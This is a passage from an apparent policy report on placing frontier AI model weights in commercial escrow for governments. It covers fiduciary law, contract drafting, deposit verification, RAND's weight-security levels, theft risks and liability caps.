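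The law might require more of an escrow agent than the contract does if the agent is a fiduciary, someone legally required to be loyal to another person, as a trustee must be to the beneficiaries of a trust. A fiduciary may not profit secretly from the position or put its own interests first. The Iron Mountain form never uses the word "fiduciary". It describes the firm as an independent contractor and rules out partnership and employment, but this doesn't settle whether the firm is a fiduciary, since a solicitor is both an independent contractor and a fiduciary.

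American courts commonly treat escrow agents as fiduciaries for both sides, but with a narrow duty. In *Summit Financial Holdings v. Continental Lawyers Title* (2002), an escrow company followed its instructions and repaid a loan to the original lender, although the lender had already transferred the loan to Summit. The Supreme Court of California described an escrow holder as an agent and fiduciary of the parties, obliged only to carry out their instructions. The company owed nothing to Summit, which was not a party to the escrow. A government that relied on an ally's escrow contract without signing it would probably have no claim either. In *Takayama v. Schaefer* (1998), a New York appeal court likened the escrow agent to a trustee who must not deliver the property unless the parties have strictly complied with the conditions.

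English law does not treat every escrow agent as a fiduciary. The closest traditional role is the stakeholder, who holds a deposit until it is clear which of two people should have it. In *Potters v Loppert* (1973), the court let an estate agent keep the interest on a buyer's deposit it had held as a stakeholder. A trustee would have had to hand over the interest, but the stakeholder's duties were closer to contractual ones. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett defined a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that give rise to a relationship of trust and confidence. An escrow agent that promises only to follow a timetable looks more like a stakeholder, though one that promised a government to guard its interests could well be a fiduciary.

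These cases concern houses, loans and deposits of money. No leading case in either country appears to decide whether a software escrow agent is a fiduciary, let alone one that holds a deposit for a state. A government should treat the question as unsettled and write the duties it wants into the contract.

Escrow agents often try to exclude fiduciary duties in advance. A money escrow agreement on file with the Colorado Department of Natural Resources gives the agent "no fiduciary or discretionary duties of any kind". Escrow London's subtler clause lets it do business with either party on matters outside the escrow "as freely as if it were not escrow agent". A developer could become Escrow London's largest customer for other services while Escrow London held the government's deposit.

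Courts give such clauses considerable effect. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), a Privy Council decision on appeal from Bermuda, an estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. He did not tell the second owner that the same buyer wanted both, although the information would have been valuable to that owner. The judges found no breach, because everyone knows that estate agents act for competing sellers, and the contract had to be interpreted with that in mind. An escrow agent could similarly argue that a government which signed the Escrow London clause had accepted the agent's other dealings with the developer.

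The law limits what a disclaimer can excuse, though. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal allowed a clause to excuse a trustee even from gross negligence, but not from dishonesty, because a trustee without a duty of honesty would not be a trustee. In the United States, under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, people can consent to conduct by their agents that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must obtain that consent in good faith and disclose the important facts, and the consent must cover specific acts or a type of act that the parties could expect. So a general disclaimer would probably not protect an escrow agent that secretly copied a deposit for an intelligence service.

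A fiduciary duty would do much less to get the weights released. In the case of Mothew, a solicitor who acted for both a lender and the borrowers, Lord Justice Millett said that someone in that position must serve each client in good faith and must not let his duty to one influence how he serves the other. If he can't meet his obligations to one without failing the other, he may have to stop acting for at least one of them, and preferably both. For an escrow agent facing a government's demand and a developer's denial, this suggests holding the deposit and letting a court decide.

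American law gives an escrow agent the same incentive. In *Virtanen v. O'Connell* (2006), a California appeal court held a lawyer liable because he was holding share certificates for a sale and passed them on after the seller had demanded them back. An escrow agent runs a similar risk if it releases weights over an objection, and very little risk if it waits for a ruling.

A fiduciary duty would also do little about carelessness. The lender in *Mothew* lost its claim for breach of fiduciary duty because the solicitor had made an honest mistake, which the court distinguished from disloyalty. If thieves took the weights because the escrow agent had guarded them poorly, the government would usually have to rely on the contract or the law of negligence. The duty is most useful against an escrow agent that lies about its interests, as Crypto AG did, but only after someone discovers the lie.

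### What better drafting could fix

Escrow firms are used to changing their standard contracts. In *Negotiating a Software Escrow Agreement* (2023), Escode offers to widen or narrow the standard release events. NCC Group's *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018) let a client propose its own agreement for the firm to review. The three parties could fix most of the defects above before a cut-off if all of them were willing.

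The release condition is the easiest to repair. It should depend on what happens to the service, regardless of who is to blame. For example, it could be met when the government has been unable to use the model for 30 days in a row for any reason other than its own breach. It should apply even when the law excuses the developer, and the government's escrow rights should survive the end of the main contract. One version of the NCC wording on Law Insider already links release to another agreement. Under it, the customer may claim the source code when it uses a right in its main contract to take over the supplier's work.

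A condition of this kind would also simplify disputes. An expert could check in an afternoon whether a model answers a government's requests, and the government's own records would show when it stopped answering, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a supplier maintained its software properly.

Running the waiting period and the dispute at the same time could shorten the timetable without making a premature release more likely. The government would apply on the first day of a cut-off, and the escrow agent would notify the developer that day. The developer would have 14 days to object, with a sworn statement and evidence, and an expert would have another 14 to decide. On the thirtieth day, the escrow agent would release the weights if the expert had found for the government and the service was still off. If the service returned after 18 days, the weights would stay in escrow.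 The government would have to go a month without the model, which may be too long if it uses the model to defend its networks.

To prepare for termination, the parties could name a successor agent and sign the transfer instructions at the start, so that the developer could not later block the transfer by withholding its signature. The first agent would have no right to leave until the successor had confirmed that it held a complete copy, and it could never erase the only copy without the government's consent. Early signatures would help less if a new export rule made the transfer unlawful, so the successor should already hold a copy or at least be in the same country as the first agent.

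The contract could also restrict interpleader to a named court and require the weights to stay in the vault during the case. It could replace a vague fiduciary duty with specific promises to make no copies beyond those the contract allows, to disclose any other business with the developer or with a state, and to favor neither side's customers over the other's. Some problems would remain whatever the parties wrote. Under the Iron Mountain form, a law that forbids the release suspends the firm's obligations while it applies, and deleting that clause would not make the release lawful.

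The escrow agent would also want much more money. In 2016 Iron Mountain charged $2,575 to set up an agreement and $2,000 a year to maintain it for one beneficiary, plus $750 to review custom terms. At those prices a firm can afford to do little more than forward letters, and its right to leave on 60 days' notice helps keep the price low. A government that wanted the firm to stay through a dispute with the firm's home state would need a commitment that no escrow firm is known to have sold.

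## Checking that the deposited weights are complete and work

A government gets only what the developer deposited, however good the contract is, and deposits are often incomplete. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ*, an old page still on Escode's website, reports that over 76 per cent of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. Engineers needed more input from the developer to compile 92 per cent of those they examined, and 38 per cent had no build instructions. Jordaan, in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, a post for the escrow firm Codekeeper, writes that almost no deposits are complete or usable when the firm first tests them.

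Both firms sell tests, so they have a reason to publish alarming figures. Customers may also mostly order tests of deposits they already doubt. Even if the true share were half as large, a government would be unwise to rely on an untested deposit. In a cut-off, the law might forbid the developer from answering questions about what is missing.

### What a usable deposit holds

| Part | Purpose | If it is missing |
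|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | There is no model to run |
| Architecture | Describes the calculation that uses the weights | Nobody knows where each number goes |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered pieces (tokens) the model works on, and back | The model receives gibberish |
| Serving code | Loads the weights onto chips and handles requests | The government's engineers have to write it |
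| Hardware specification | Lists the chips, memory and drivers | The government may buy the wrong machines |
| Safeguards | Filters and other models that run around the main one | The model helps with requests the developer would block |
| Documentation | Gives settings, build steps and known faults | Every fault takes longer to find |

These parts can differ greatly in size, as they do in Kimi K3. A copy of the release on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, has 118 files. The 96 weight files make up almost all of its 1.56 terabytes, while the Python programs that prepare the model's input are 7 to 23 kilobytes each. Losing one of those small programs could be as bad as losing some of the weights.

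The release was still not enough to run the model. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the engineers behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, had to redesign part of its memory system for Kimi K3. At launch, their version could be run only from ready-made packages that included the other software it needed. Someone who tried older Nvidia chips reported in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that a rival program worked but vLLM had a memory bug when loading the weights. Outsiders could do this work because Moonshot had published the model. Nobody outside a closed developer has written serving code for its models, so the developer would have to deposit its own code.

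That code may also be tied to particular chips. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that it runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, each of which needs its own optimisations. A government that owned only Nvidia chips would need the Nvidia version of the code.

Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski call the safeguards that assessors switched off in closed models "system-level". According to the model card in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks in one coding test, which seems to mean another model took over. A deposit of Fable 5's weights alone would not include that other model.

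A government that only wanted to keep a model running would not need the training data, which can take up far more storage than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models whose training data takes up 21.6 terabytes, while the final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes.

### Size and computing power

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot published most of them at 4 bits and some at higher precision, so the published weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 21 minutes. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, but a model ten times as large as Kimi K3 would still fit on a few large disks.

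Running the model is harder because the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. vLLM recommends either a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the model "can barely fit" into, or at least 16 of the smaller B200s. An escrow agent that tests business software has no other use for such machines.

### What escrow firms sell as AI escrow

Escode's list for AI escrow doesn't mention the tokenizer or the safeguards. Its list for ordinary software does include images that replicate the full production setup, which could hold the serving code. A government would have to write the missing items into the contract.

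Codekeeper's *AI escrow* covers models, their deployment settings, prompts, and the workflows built around them. But a customer can't deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider, which undermines Jordaan's argument that the Fable 5 shutdown shows the need for the product. Only Anthropic could have deposited Fable 5, so a customer would have recovered its prompts and workflows but needed a different model to run them on.

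There is no public record of an escrow firm holding a frontier model. The nearest precedent is an arrangement between Anthropic, Amazon and the messaging company Slack. From 2023, Slack ran Anthropic's models in what it calls an escrow virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of Amazon's cloud network. Slack could not see the weights, and Anthropic could not see Slack's data. Slack describes Amazon as the "trusted broker" between them. This suggests that a developer may be willing to let another company run its weights for a customer, at least when that company is a large cloud provider. The arrangement was not true escrow, though, because no event would have entitled Slack to receive the weights. New model versions also became available there weeks or months later than on Amazon's main AI service, although all three companies wanted the arrangement to work.

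### The usual levels of verification

The Iron Mountain form published by the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget offers a file list test and four higher levels of testing. Without these tests, Iron Mountain only compares the deposit with the developer's description of it.

In the file list test, an engineer checks that the files are readable, lists them and scans them for viruses. This would reveal whether any of Kimi K3's weight files were missing, because Moonshot numbered them from 1 to 96. The engineer could also compare the files' total size with the number of weights. But a file of random numbers would pass if it had the right name and length. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* warns that an AI deposit can pass such checks and still fail to run.

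At Level 1, the inventory, an engineer checks the deposit for instructions and lists everything needed to recreate the developer's working environment. For a frontier model, the engineer should notice at this stage if the serving code relies on an internal program that the developer did not deposit.

At level 2, the engineer compiles the program from its source code, which proves that the source code is complete. An engineer could compile the serving code in the same way, but could not rebuild the weights, because repeating the training would cost too much and would produce different numbers. The escrow agent instead has to load the deposited weights and see whether the model answers.

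A Level 3 check compares the compiled program with the one on the customer's machines. A bank has that program, but a government that uses a model through an API has only the model's answers to compare against.

At level 4, the engineer installs the product and runs tests the parties have agreed on. This is feasible for a model. Moonshot's check of whether hosting companies run its models properly took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Passing such a test would show that the vault holds a good model, but not that this is the model the government has been using.

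### Whether it is the right model

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and with a modern hash nobody knows how to construct a different file that gives the same code. If the developer calculates the hash when it makes the deposit and the escrow agent gets the same result a year later, the file has not changed.

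A matching hash doesn't show that the developer deposited the right file. Developers save many versions of a model during training (the largest K2-Horizon model has 68), and an employee could send the wrong one. A developer could also deliberately deposit a weaker model to protect its best one. To confirm that the deposited model is the one in use, someone would also have to calculate the hash of the files on the developer's servers. Even then, the hashes might not match, because the developer may have a different file for each kind of chip.

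A more direct check is to give the deposited copy and the live service the same prompts. Even identical copies give different answers, because models generate text partly at random, so testers have to compare many answers statistically. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts and settings, collecting repeated answers from both sides, and testing whether the two sets could have come from the same source. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes such a test by Gao and colleagues, which used about ten answers per prompt and detected a typical alteration to the model about 77 per cent of the time.

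Outsiders can't normally use such a test to identify a closed model, since they have no copy to compare with the service. An escrow agent would have one, but it would still have to interpret the results carefully, because a mismatch may be innocent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues audited services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third deviated from the published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights and settings are the same. Faults in the live service would also distort the results. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug on Google's chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025, and a perfect deposit might have failed a comparison made during that time. Prompts that trigger a fallback to another model would cause false alarms too.

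A match is not conclusive either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software tests alone unreliable against subtle substitutions. The developer could make the test stricter by sharing the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The escrow agent could then compare individual answers almost word for word, instead of comparing only the overall pattern of answers. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of test.

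A dishonest developer that had put a weaker model in the vault could recognise prompts agreed in advance and answer them with that model. The government should therefore choose some prompts itself and send them through its ordinary accounts, mixed with normal work. The developer could then pass only by serving the weaker model to the government all the time, which the government would probably notice.

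### Where to run the tests

Someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the escrow agent holds only an encrypted file, it can do little more than check the hash. The Iron Mountain form requires the developer to deposit the decryption keys for any encrypted files, so that Iron Mountain can read and test them. With frontier weights, someone with access to the machines could copy the model during every test, so the agent would have to protect the decrypted copy as well.

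According to Escode's *Software Escrow Verification*, tests can take place at the customer's site, in Escode's environment or at the supplier's site. Testing at the customer's site would give the government the decrypted weights before any release condition had occurred. Testing in Escode's environment would require a cluster of chips, and renting one would expose the weights to another company.

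Testing at the developer's site protects secrecy best and resembles what Escode already does. Its *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* describes a consultant watching the supplier rebuild the program and writing a report that later serves as a guide. For a model, the consultant could watch the developer's staff load the files onto an empty cluster, disconnect it from the network and run the prompts. The staff would then encrypt the same files and calculate a hash of the encrypted version. The escrow agent could check the copy in its vault against that hash without holding readable weights.

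But the developer would control the machines, so the consultant would have to trust what they displayed. The test would also be unrealistic. According to Iron Mountain's FAQ, testing away from the developer's office is crucial because the customer will have to manage without the developer after a release. As a compromise, outside engineers could do the work at the developer's site, on machines that the escrow agent brings and leaves behind. Sealed hardware that can prove what it is running might eventually make this compromise unnecessary.

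### How often to update the deposit

A tested deposit soon goes out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, K2.6 on 20 April and K3 on 16 July, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). With a release about every twelve weeks, a deposit updated once a year could fall four versions behind.

Codekeeper and Escode both offer daily automatic copying. This suits prompts and program code, which change constantly. A developer replaces its weights much less often, and a permanent connection from its servers to an outside vault would give thieves another way in. Requiring a new deposit with each release would be safer.

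The contract could require the developer to deposit each new version within two weeks of the government getting access to it, and the escrow agent to test it within two more weeks. The agent would keep the old version until the new one passed. With a release every twelve weeks, the tested copy would be one version behind about a third of the time. The duty to deposit should also cover changes to the serving code and safeguards, which can happen between releases. Unlike Iron Mountain under its form contract, the escrow agent should have to report a missed deadline to the government immediately.

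### What testing would cost

Published prices are for much simpler work than checking a frontier model's weights. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists a deposit analysis at $1,095. Iron Mountain charged $2,750 for a file list test and $5,250 for an inventory, and quoted separately for higher levels of verification. Codekeeper charges $599 a month for basic AI escrow and $1,019 a month for a plan with up to four test rebuilds a year. Four rebuilds would be almost enough for a developer that releases a model every twelve weeks, but the offer covers only "supported technology stacks", which are unlikely to include a frontier developer's private serving code.

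The computing time for a test need not cost much. A 15-hour test, as long as Moonshot's, would use 240 chip-hours on 16 chips and cost $2,400 at an assumed $10 per chip-hour. But that price is for chips in a shared data centre, where a developer would be reckless to decrypt its best model. The main expense would be a closed cluster that sits idle between tests, along with vetted engineers who know how to run a frontier model and are available at every release.

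## Protecting the weights from theft

The better an escrow agent tests a deposit, the more useful the deposit becomes to a thief. Someone who broke into a developer's systems might have to collect the weights, serving code and documentation from different places, but the escrow agent keeps them together in a package that already works without the developer's help. A government therefore needs to know which thieves the agent could keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, provides the usual scale for judging this.

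### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how well five classes of attacker could use each one. Each of their security levels (SLs) is the protection a holder needs against one of those classes, and it includes everything from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
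|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few ways to reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, protections built into hardware, four layers |
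| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL3 mainly reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Authorised staff use the model through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team attacks the system to find its weaknesses and tests what a dishonest employee could do.

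At SL4, the holder must assume that attackers know of unpublished software flaws, so it builds the most important protections into hardware. One is a limit on how fast data can leave. If the only line out carried 1 megabit per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 144 days. Another is confidential computing, in which the processor protects the weights even while the model is running. SL4 also requires the holder to vet its investors. For Escode, that would include the backers of Estoril, the Luxembourg partnership with a minority stake.

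SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. It also rules out any backup way to recover a key, so if an escrow agent following SL5 lost its key, it would still have the deposit but nobody could read it. In 2024, RAND thought that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

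The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also did not design the levels as a certification scheme, so a firm that claims to meet SL4 is giving its own opinion. The ranking of attackers may also be out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, so a vault that could have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 might not stop one using a 2026 model.

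### How secure the developers are

Work on SL5 has since produced only a first draft of a standard. That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to defend against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It would keep the weights in enclaves, which are closed sections of a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only software that the developer had tested and signed. Even the most thoroughly vetted staff would have to work in pairs.

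The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft starts with buildings, chips and staff vetting because these take years to arrange. Some of the technology is not ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and chip makers do not promise security against physical attacks.

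Developers are well below that level. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the task force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it protects the weights of its most capable models against most attackers who don't work for a state. This claim did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. Those insiders include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Since RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, Anthropic seems to have fallen slightly short of it. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could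 substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any particular security measures.

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026 and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, but does not promise that Anthropic will reach that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that such a promise might cause it to fall behind competitors that had not taken on the same burden. An escrow agent doesn't train models, so it would not face that risk, but it would compete on price with companies that sell ordinary escrow for a few thousand dollars a year.

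### What escrow firms promise

Iron Mountain's *Escrow protection for licensees*, an old sales page on an Escode website, describes vaults with backup power, noncombustible construction, gas-based fire suppression and access controls. Staff track each deposit from arrival to release, and the firm encrypts electronic deposits and transfers them over secure protocols. Three of the four vault features guard against fire or power cuts, which are probably more likely than espionage to destroy or expose a bank's source code.

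The Iron Mountain contract form that the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget published is less specific. Its standard of care depends partly on how the firm protects "its own confidential information". For an escrow firm, that means things like client lists, prices and payroll records, which no state would mount a billion-dollar operation to steal.

The form also allows more copies, and lets more people handle them, than a government might expect. Iron Mountain may copy the deposit as far as its services reasonably require, and may hire subcontractors to test it. For $750 a year, it will keep a second copy at another site. This helps a bank, which mainly worries about losing the code. A government would want a spare copy too, but every copy needs the same protection as the original.

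The parties could replace the general promise with a list of measures taken from RAND's security levels. The contract might require that two people from different employers be present at every opening of the vault, and that a team chosen jointly by the government and the developer try to break in every year. If the firm dropped one of these measures to save money, the government could show a breach of contract before anyone had stolen anything.

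### What the audits test

Escrow firms often cite outside audits as evidence of their security. The two most common are for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of American report on a service company's controls.

To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a firm decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls to reduce those risks. An auditor then checks that the firm follows its own system. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines the firm's controls against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

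These audits can show that a firm is careless. An auditor might pick 20 employees who left during the year and check whether the firm cancelled their passes on time. But the auditor would not notice that a vault administrator with a valid pass was also working for a foreign intelligence service. Auditors also do not normally search for unknown flaws in the vault's software or try to bribe the guards, as a state might.

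Anthropic's security shows how far apart the two standards are. The company has tried to align it broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 and has added protections specific to weights, but it does not claim to stop a state that targets it. RAND's summaries of the higher levels refer to stricter rules. The SL3 summary refers to rules for American contractors that handle sensitive government information, and the SL4 summary refers to rules for the most sensitive unclassified data that federal agencies keep in the cloud.

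A government should still ask for the audits, because a firm that fails them is unlikely to reach even SL2. The government should read the full audit report and check which sites it covers, since an ISO 27001 certificate can apply to a firm's head office but not its vault.

### Carrying the weights to the vault

The form says that when Iron Mountain has to transport a deposit, it will use "a commercially recognized overnight carrier such as Federal Express or United Parcel Service", and that it accepts no responsibility for a loss on the way. In 2005, Time Warner announced that Iron Mountain had lost 40 Time Warner backup tapes in transit. The tapes held personal data on about 600,000 current and former employees.

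Moving weights on disks can be reasonable. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for large transfers out of an enclave, partly because they are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state. If a thief takes an encrypted disk but not the key, the weights stay secret. Under the Iron Mountain form, this protection is easy to lose, because the depositor must supply the keys at the same time as the encrypted files and need not use a separate route. If the escrow agent gets the key to frontier weights at all, the developer should send it separately.

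OpenAI's delivery of a model to Los Alamos in 2025 shows what kind of recipient a developer has been willing to trust. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for national security research. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. A machine on such a network can't query OpenAI's public servers, so OpenAI had to supply the weights. According to NNSA (2025), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, the model runs on Venado's Nvidia chips.

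These weights went to a laboratory that already guards nuclear weapons secrets and employs people with security clearances. Anthropic similarly offers government versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, to users with at least a Secret clearance. Even there, in February 2026, the best version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic was selling the stronger Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers. Both developers were supplying their own government. A foreign government that wanted weights deposited in a commercial vault would be asking them to accept a less secure site for a customer they have less reason to trust.

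### Incidents at storage firms

The most recent publicised incident at Iron Mountain was minor. On 2 February 2026 Everest, a Russian-language extortion group, said it had stolen 1.4 terabytes of internal documents and client data from the company, according to UpGuard's *Iron Mountain Suffers Alleged Breach According to Dark Web Reports* (2026). Iron Mountain replied that the attackers had used one compromised login to open one folder on a public-facing file-sharing site. The folder held mostly marketing material, and the company said the attack involved no customer data or ransomware, according to Teiss' *Iron Mountain reveals recent Everest cyber breach limited to marketing files*.

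Iron Mountain's account is probably closer to the truth. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* judges that Everest very likely exaggerated the theft to pressure the company. Iron Mountain had left the software escrow business more than four years before the attack, so the attack is weak evidence about the safety of deposits now with Escode.

No theft of a software escrow deposit is widely known, but this is weak evidence that deposits are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the escrow agent may never notice. An agent that did notice would have strong commercial reasons to tell only the affected customers. According to RAND, many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Escrow firms have also mostly held business software, such as payroll programs, that few intelligence services would want, so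 their record doesn't show how well they would protect a frontier model.

### Why a second copy adds risk

A thief needs to steal the weights from only one of their holders. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year and the escrow agent, independently, has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is then 14.5 per cent, nearly three times the developer's risk alone. If the agent's chance were only 1 per cent, the total would be just under 6 per cent. This is why the developer would judge the whole arrangement by the agent's security. A determined attacker would also look for the weaker holder, so spending more on securing the stronger one would not help much.

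RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's Llama in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. Meta had shared Llama with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

Attackers can also get into the developer's own systems through outsiders who have access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The group gained use of the model, which is less serious than taking its weights. Escrow would add more outsiders, including the escrow agent's engineers, the subcontractors who test the deposit and, in Escode's case, NCC Group's IT staff until at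 least May 2027.

### Whether an offline vault would be safer

An escrow agent could argue that it can protect the weights much more easily than the developer can. A developer has to keep its model running for millions of users while its researchers work on it. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude from its own systems and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are on many machines. An escrow agent has no users to serve until the weights are released from escrow, so it can keep them on an encrypted disk in a vault, disconnected from every network and accessible to only a few people.

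RAND's analysis supports much of this argument. Its SL5 measures would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when the developer needs them in production, and an escrow agent has no production use for them. Several of the 38 methods of theft RAND lists require a running model, such as tricking the model into running malicious code or training an imitation on its answers, so they don't work on weights stored on a disk in a safe. Some of RAND's experts wanted developers to give only a few dozen people access to the weights, a limit that a vault could meet far more easily than a research company.

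The remaining attacks are mostly physical or aimed at staff, such as a break-in, a bribe, a threat against an employee's family or a tampered disk. A vault has one disadvantage here compared with a data centre, because a developer can notice terabytes leaving through its network, but a thief in the vault could carry the disk out in a bag. An employee with a laptop might also be able to copy the disk and leave the original in place.

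The vault would also need to be opened regularly, because someone must deliver and check a deposit with every new release. Automatic copying would remove the vault's isolation altogether. Testing the models would be more dangerous, because an escrow agent that decrypted and ran them on its own machines would have to protect them from theft as the developer does, with far fewer security staff.

The case for an offline vault is good only if the escrow agent can't read the weights it holds. If the tests took place at the developer's site, the agent could receive an encrypted disk without a usable key. A thief who emptied the vault would then also have to steal the key from somewhere else. In that case, the extra copy might add very little to the developer's existing risk, though someone would still have to guard the key.

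### What the protection would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion is more than a hundred times Escode's yearly revenue. But most of that money would protect machines that train and run models, which an escrow agent with an offline vault would not need. Nevo also proposes small pilot sites that would run models without training them. An escrow agent that had to run its own tests would need a site closer to that size.

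There does not seem to be a published price for an offline vault at SL4, but the cost of staffing one can be roughly estimated. It takes about five people to keep one guard on duty around the clock, so four guard posts would need 20. With ten security specialists as well, and assuming an average cost of £150,000 per person including overheads, the staff would cost £4.5 million a year. That is about 7 per cent of Escode's revenue and as much as it earns from some 600 average customers. A shielded building and regular break-in tests would be extra.

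Escode could run such a vault if one or more governments paid for it, but ordinary escrow fees would not cover the cost. Recruiting staff might be harder than getting the money. RAND wants an SL4 security team to have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and to be able to find unknown software flaws itself. Few people can do this, and Escode would have to compete with the AI companies for them.

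Money can't fully replace a state's help. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to keep out spies at SL5, and suggest companies may need their government to take part. For an escrow agent, that would normally be the government of its home state. A beneficiary that chose a British vault, for example, would be better protected against other countries' spies, but the British state would help decide who could work there.

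## Liability and insurance if the weights are lost or stolen

If a thief copied the weights from an escrow agent's vault, the developer and the government could claim only as much as the contract allowed, which is usually very little.

### How contracts limit what the agent owes

Escrow firms limit their liability in two ways. A liability cap sets the most that a party must pay. A waiver of indirect loss excludes certain kinds of loss from the claim before the cap is applied. Broadly, a loss is direct if it follows naturally from the breach and indirect if it arises from the injured party's particular circumstances. If an escrow agent ruins a disk, the price of a new disk is a direct loss, while the harm a government suffers because it had no model during a cyber attack is probably indirect.

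The Iron Mountain form that the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget published caps liability at one year of fees. In 2016 the annual fees were $1,150 for the account and $850 for the beneficiary, so the cap would normally be about $2,000. In the first year it might be $4,575, if the $2,575 set-up fee counts. A claim about a specific deposit is limited to the fees "related specifically to such deposits", which could be even less. The annual account fee covers unlimited deposits, so Iron Mountain could argue that nobody had paid a fee specifically for the stolen version.

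The cap does not apply to proven gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The form is governed by Massachusetts law, under which gross negligence is hard to prove because it means something close to a lack of even slight care. A firm that had passed its audits and locked its vault would have a good defence, even if its security had little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service.

The waiver has no such exceptions. A claimant who proved gross negligence, and so escaped the cap, might still be unable to recover lost profits or other indirect losses. The waiver also covers the cost of substitute services, except substitute escrow. A government could therefore claim the price of hiring another escrow agent, up to the cap, but not the price of access to another model.

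The cap protects all three parties, so a government that received the weights and then let someone steal them could rely on it, at least for claims under the escrow agreement. A developer would therefore want a stricter promise in the main contract. The cap does not limit the developer's obligation to cover Iron Mountain's costs if anyone claims that the agent's handling of the deposit infringes a copyright or patent. This could be expensive, since authors and publishers are suing AI companies over their training data.

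Older NCC escrow contracts set a higher cap on liability but cover fewer kinds of loss. Under the wording in Law Insider's *NCC's Liability*, the firm pays up to £500,000, and only for "loss of or damage to the Material" that its negligence caused. A thief who copies a file leaves the original undamaged, so NCC could argue that it owes nothing.

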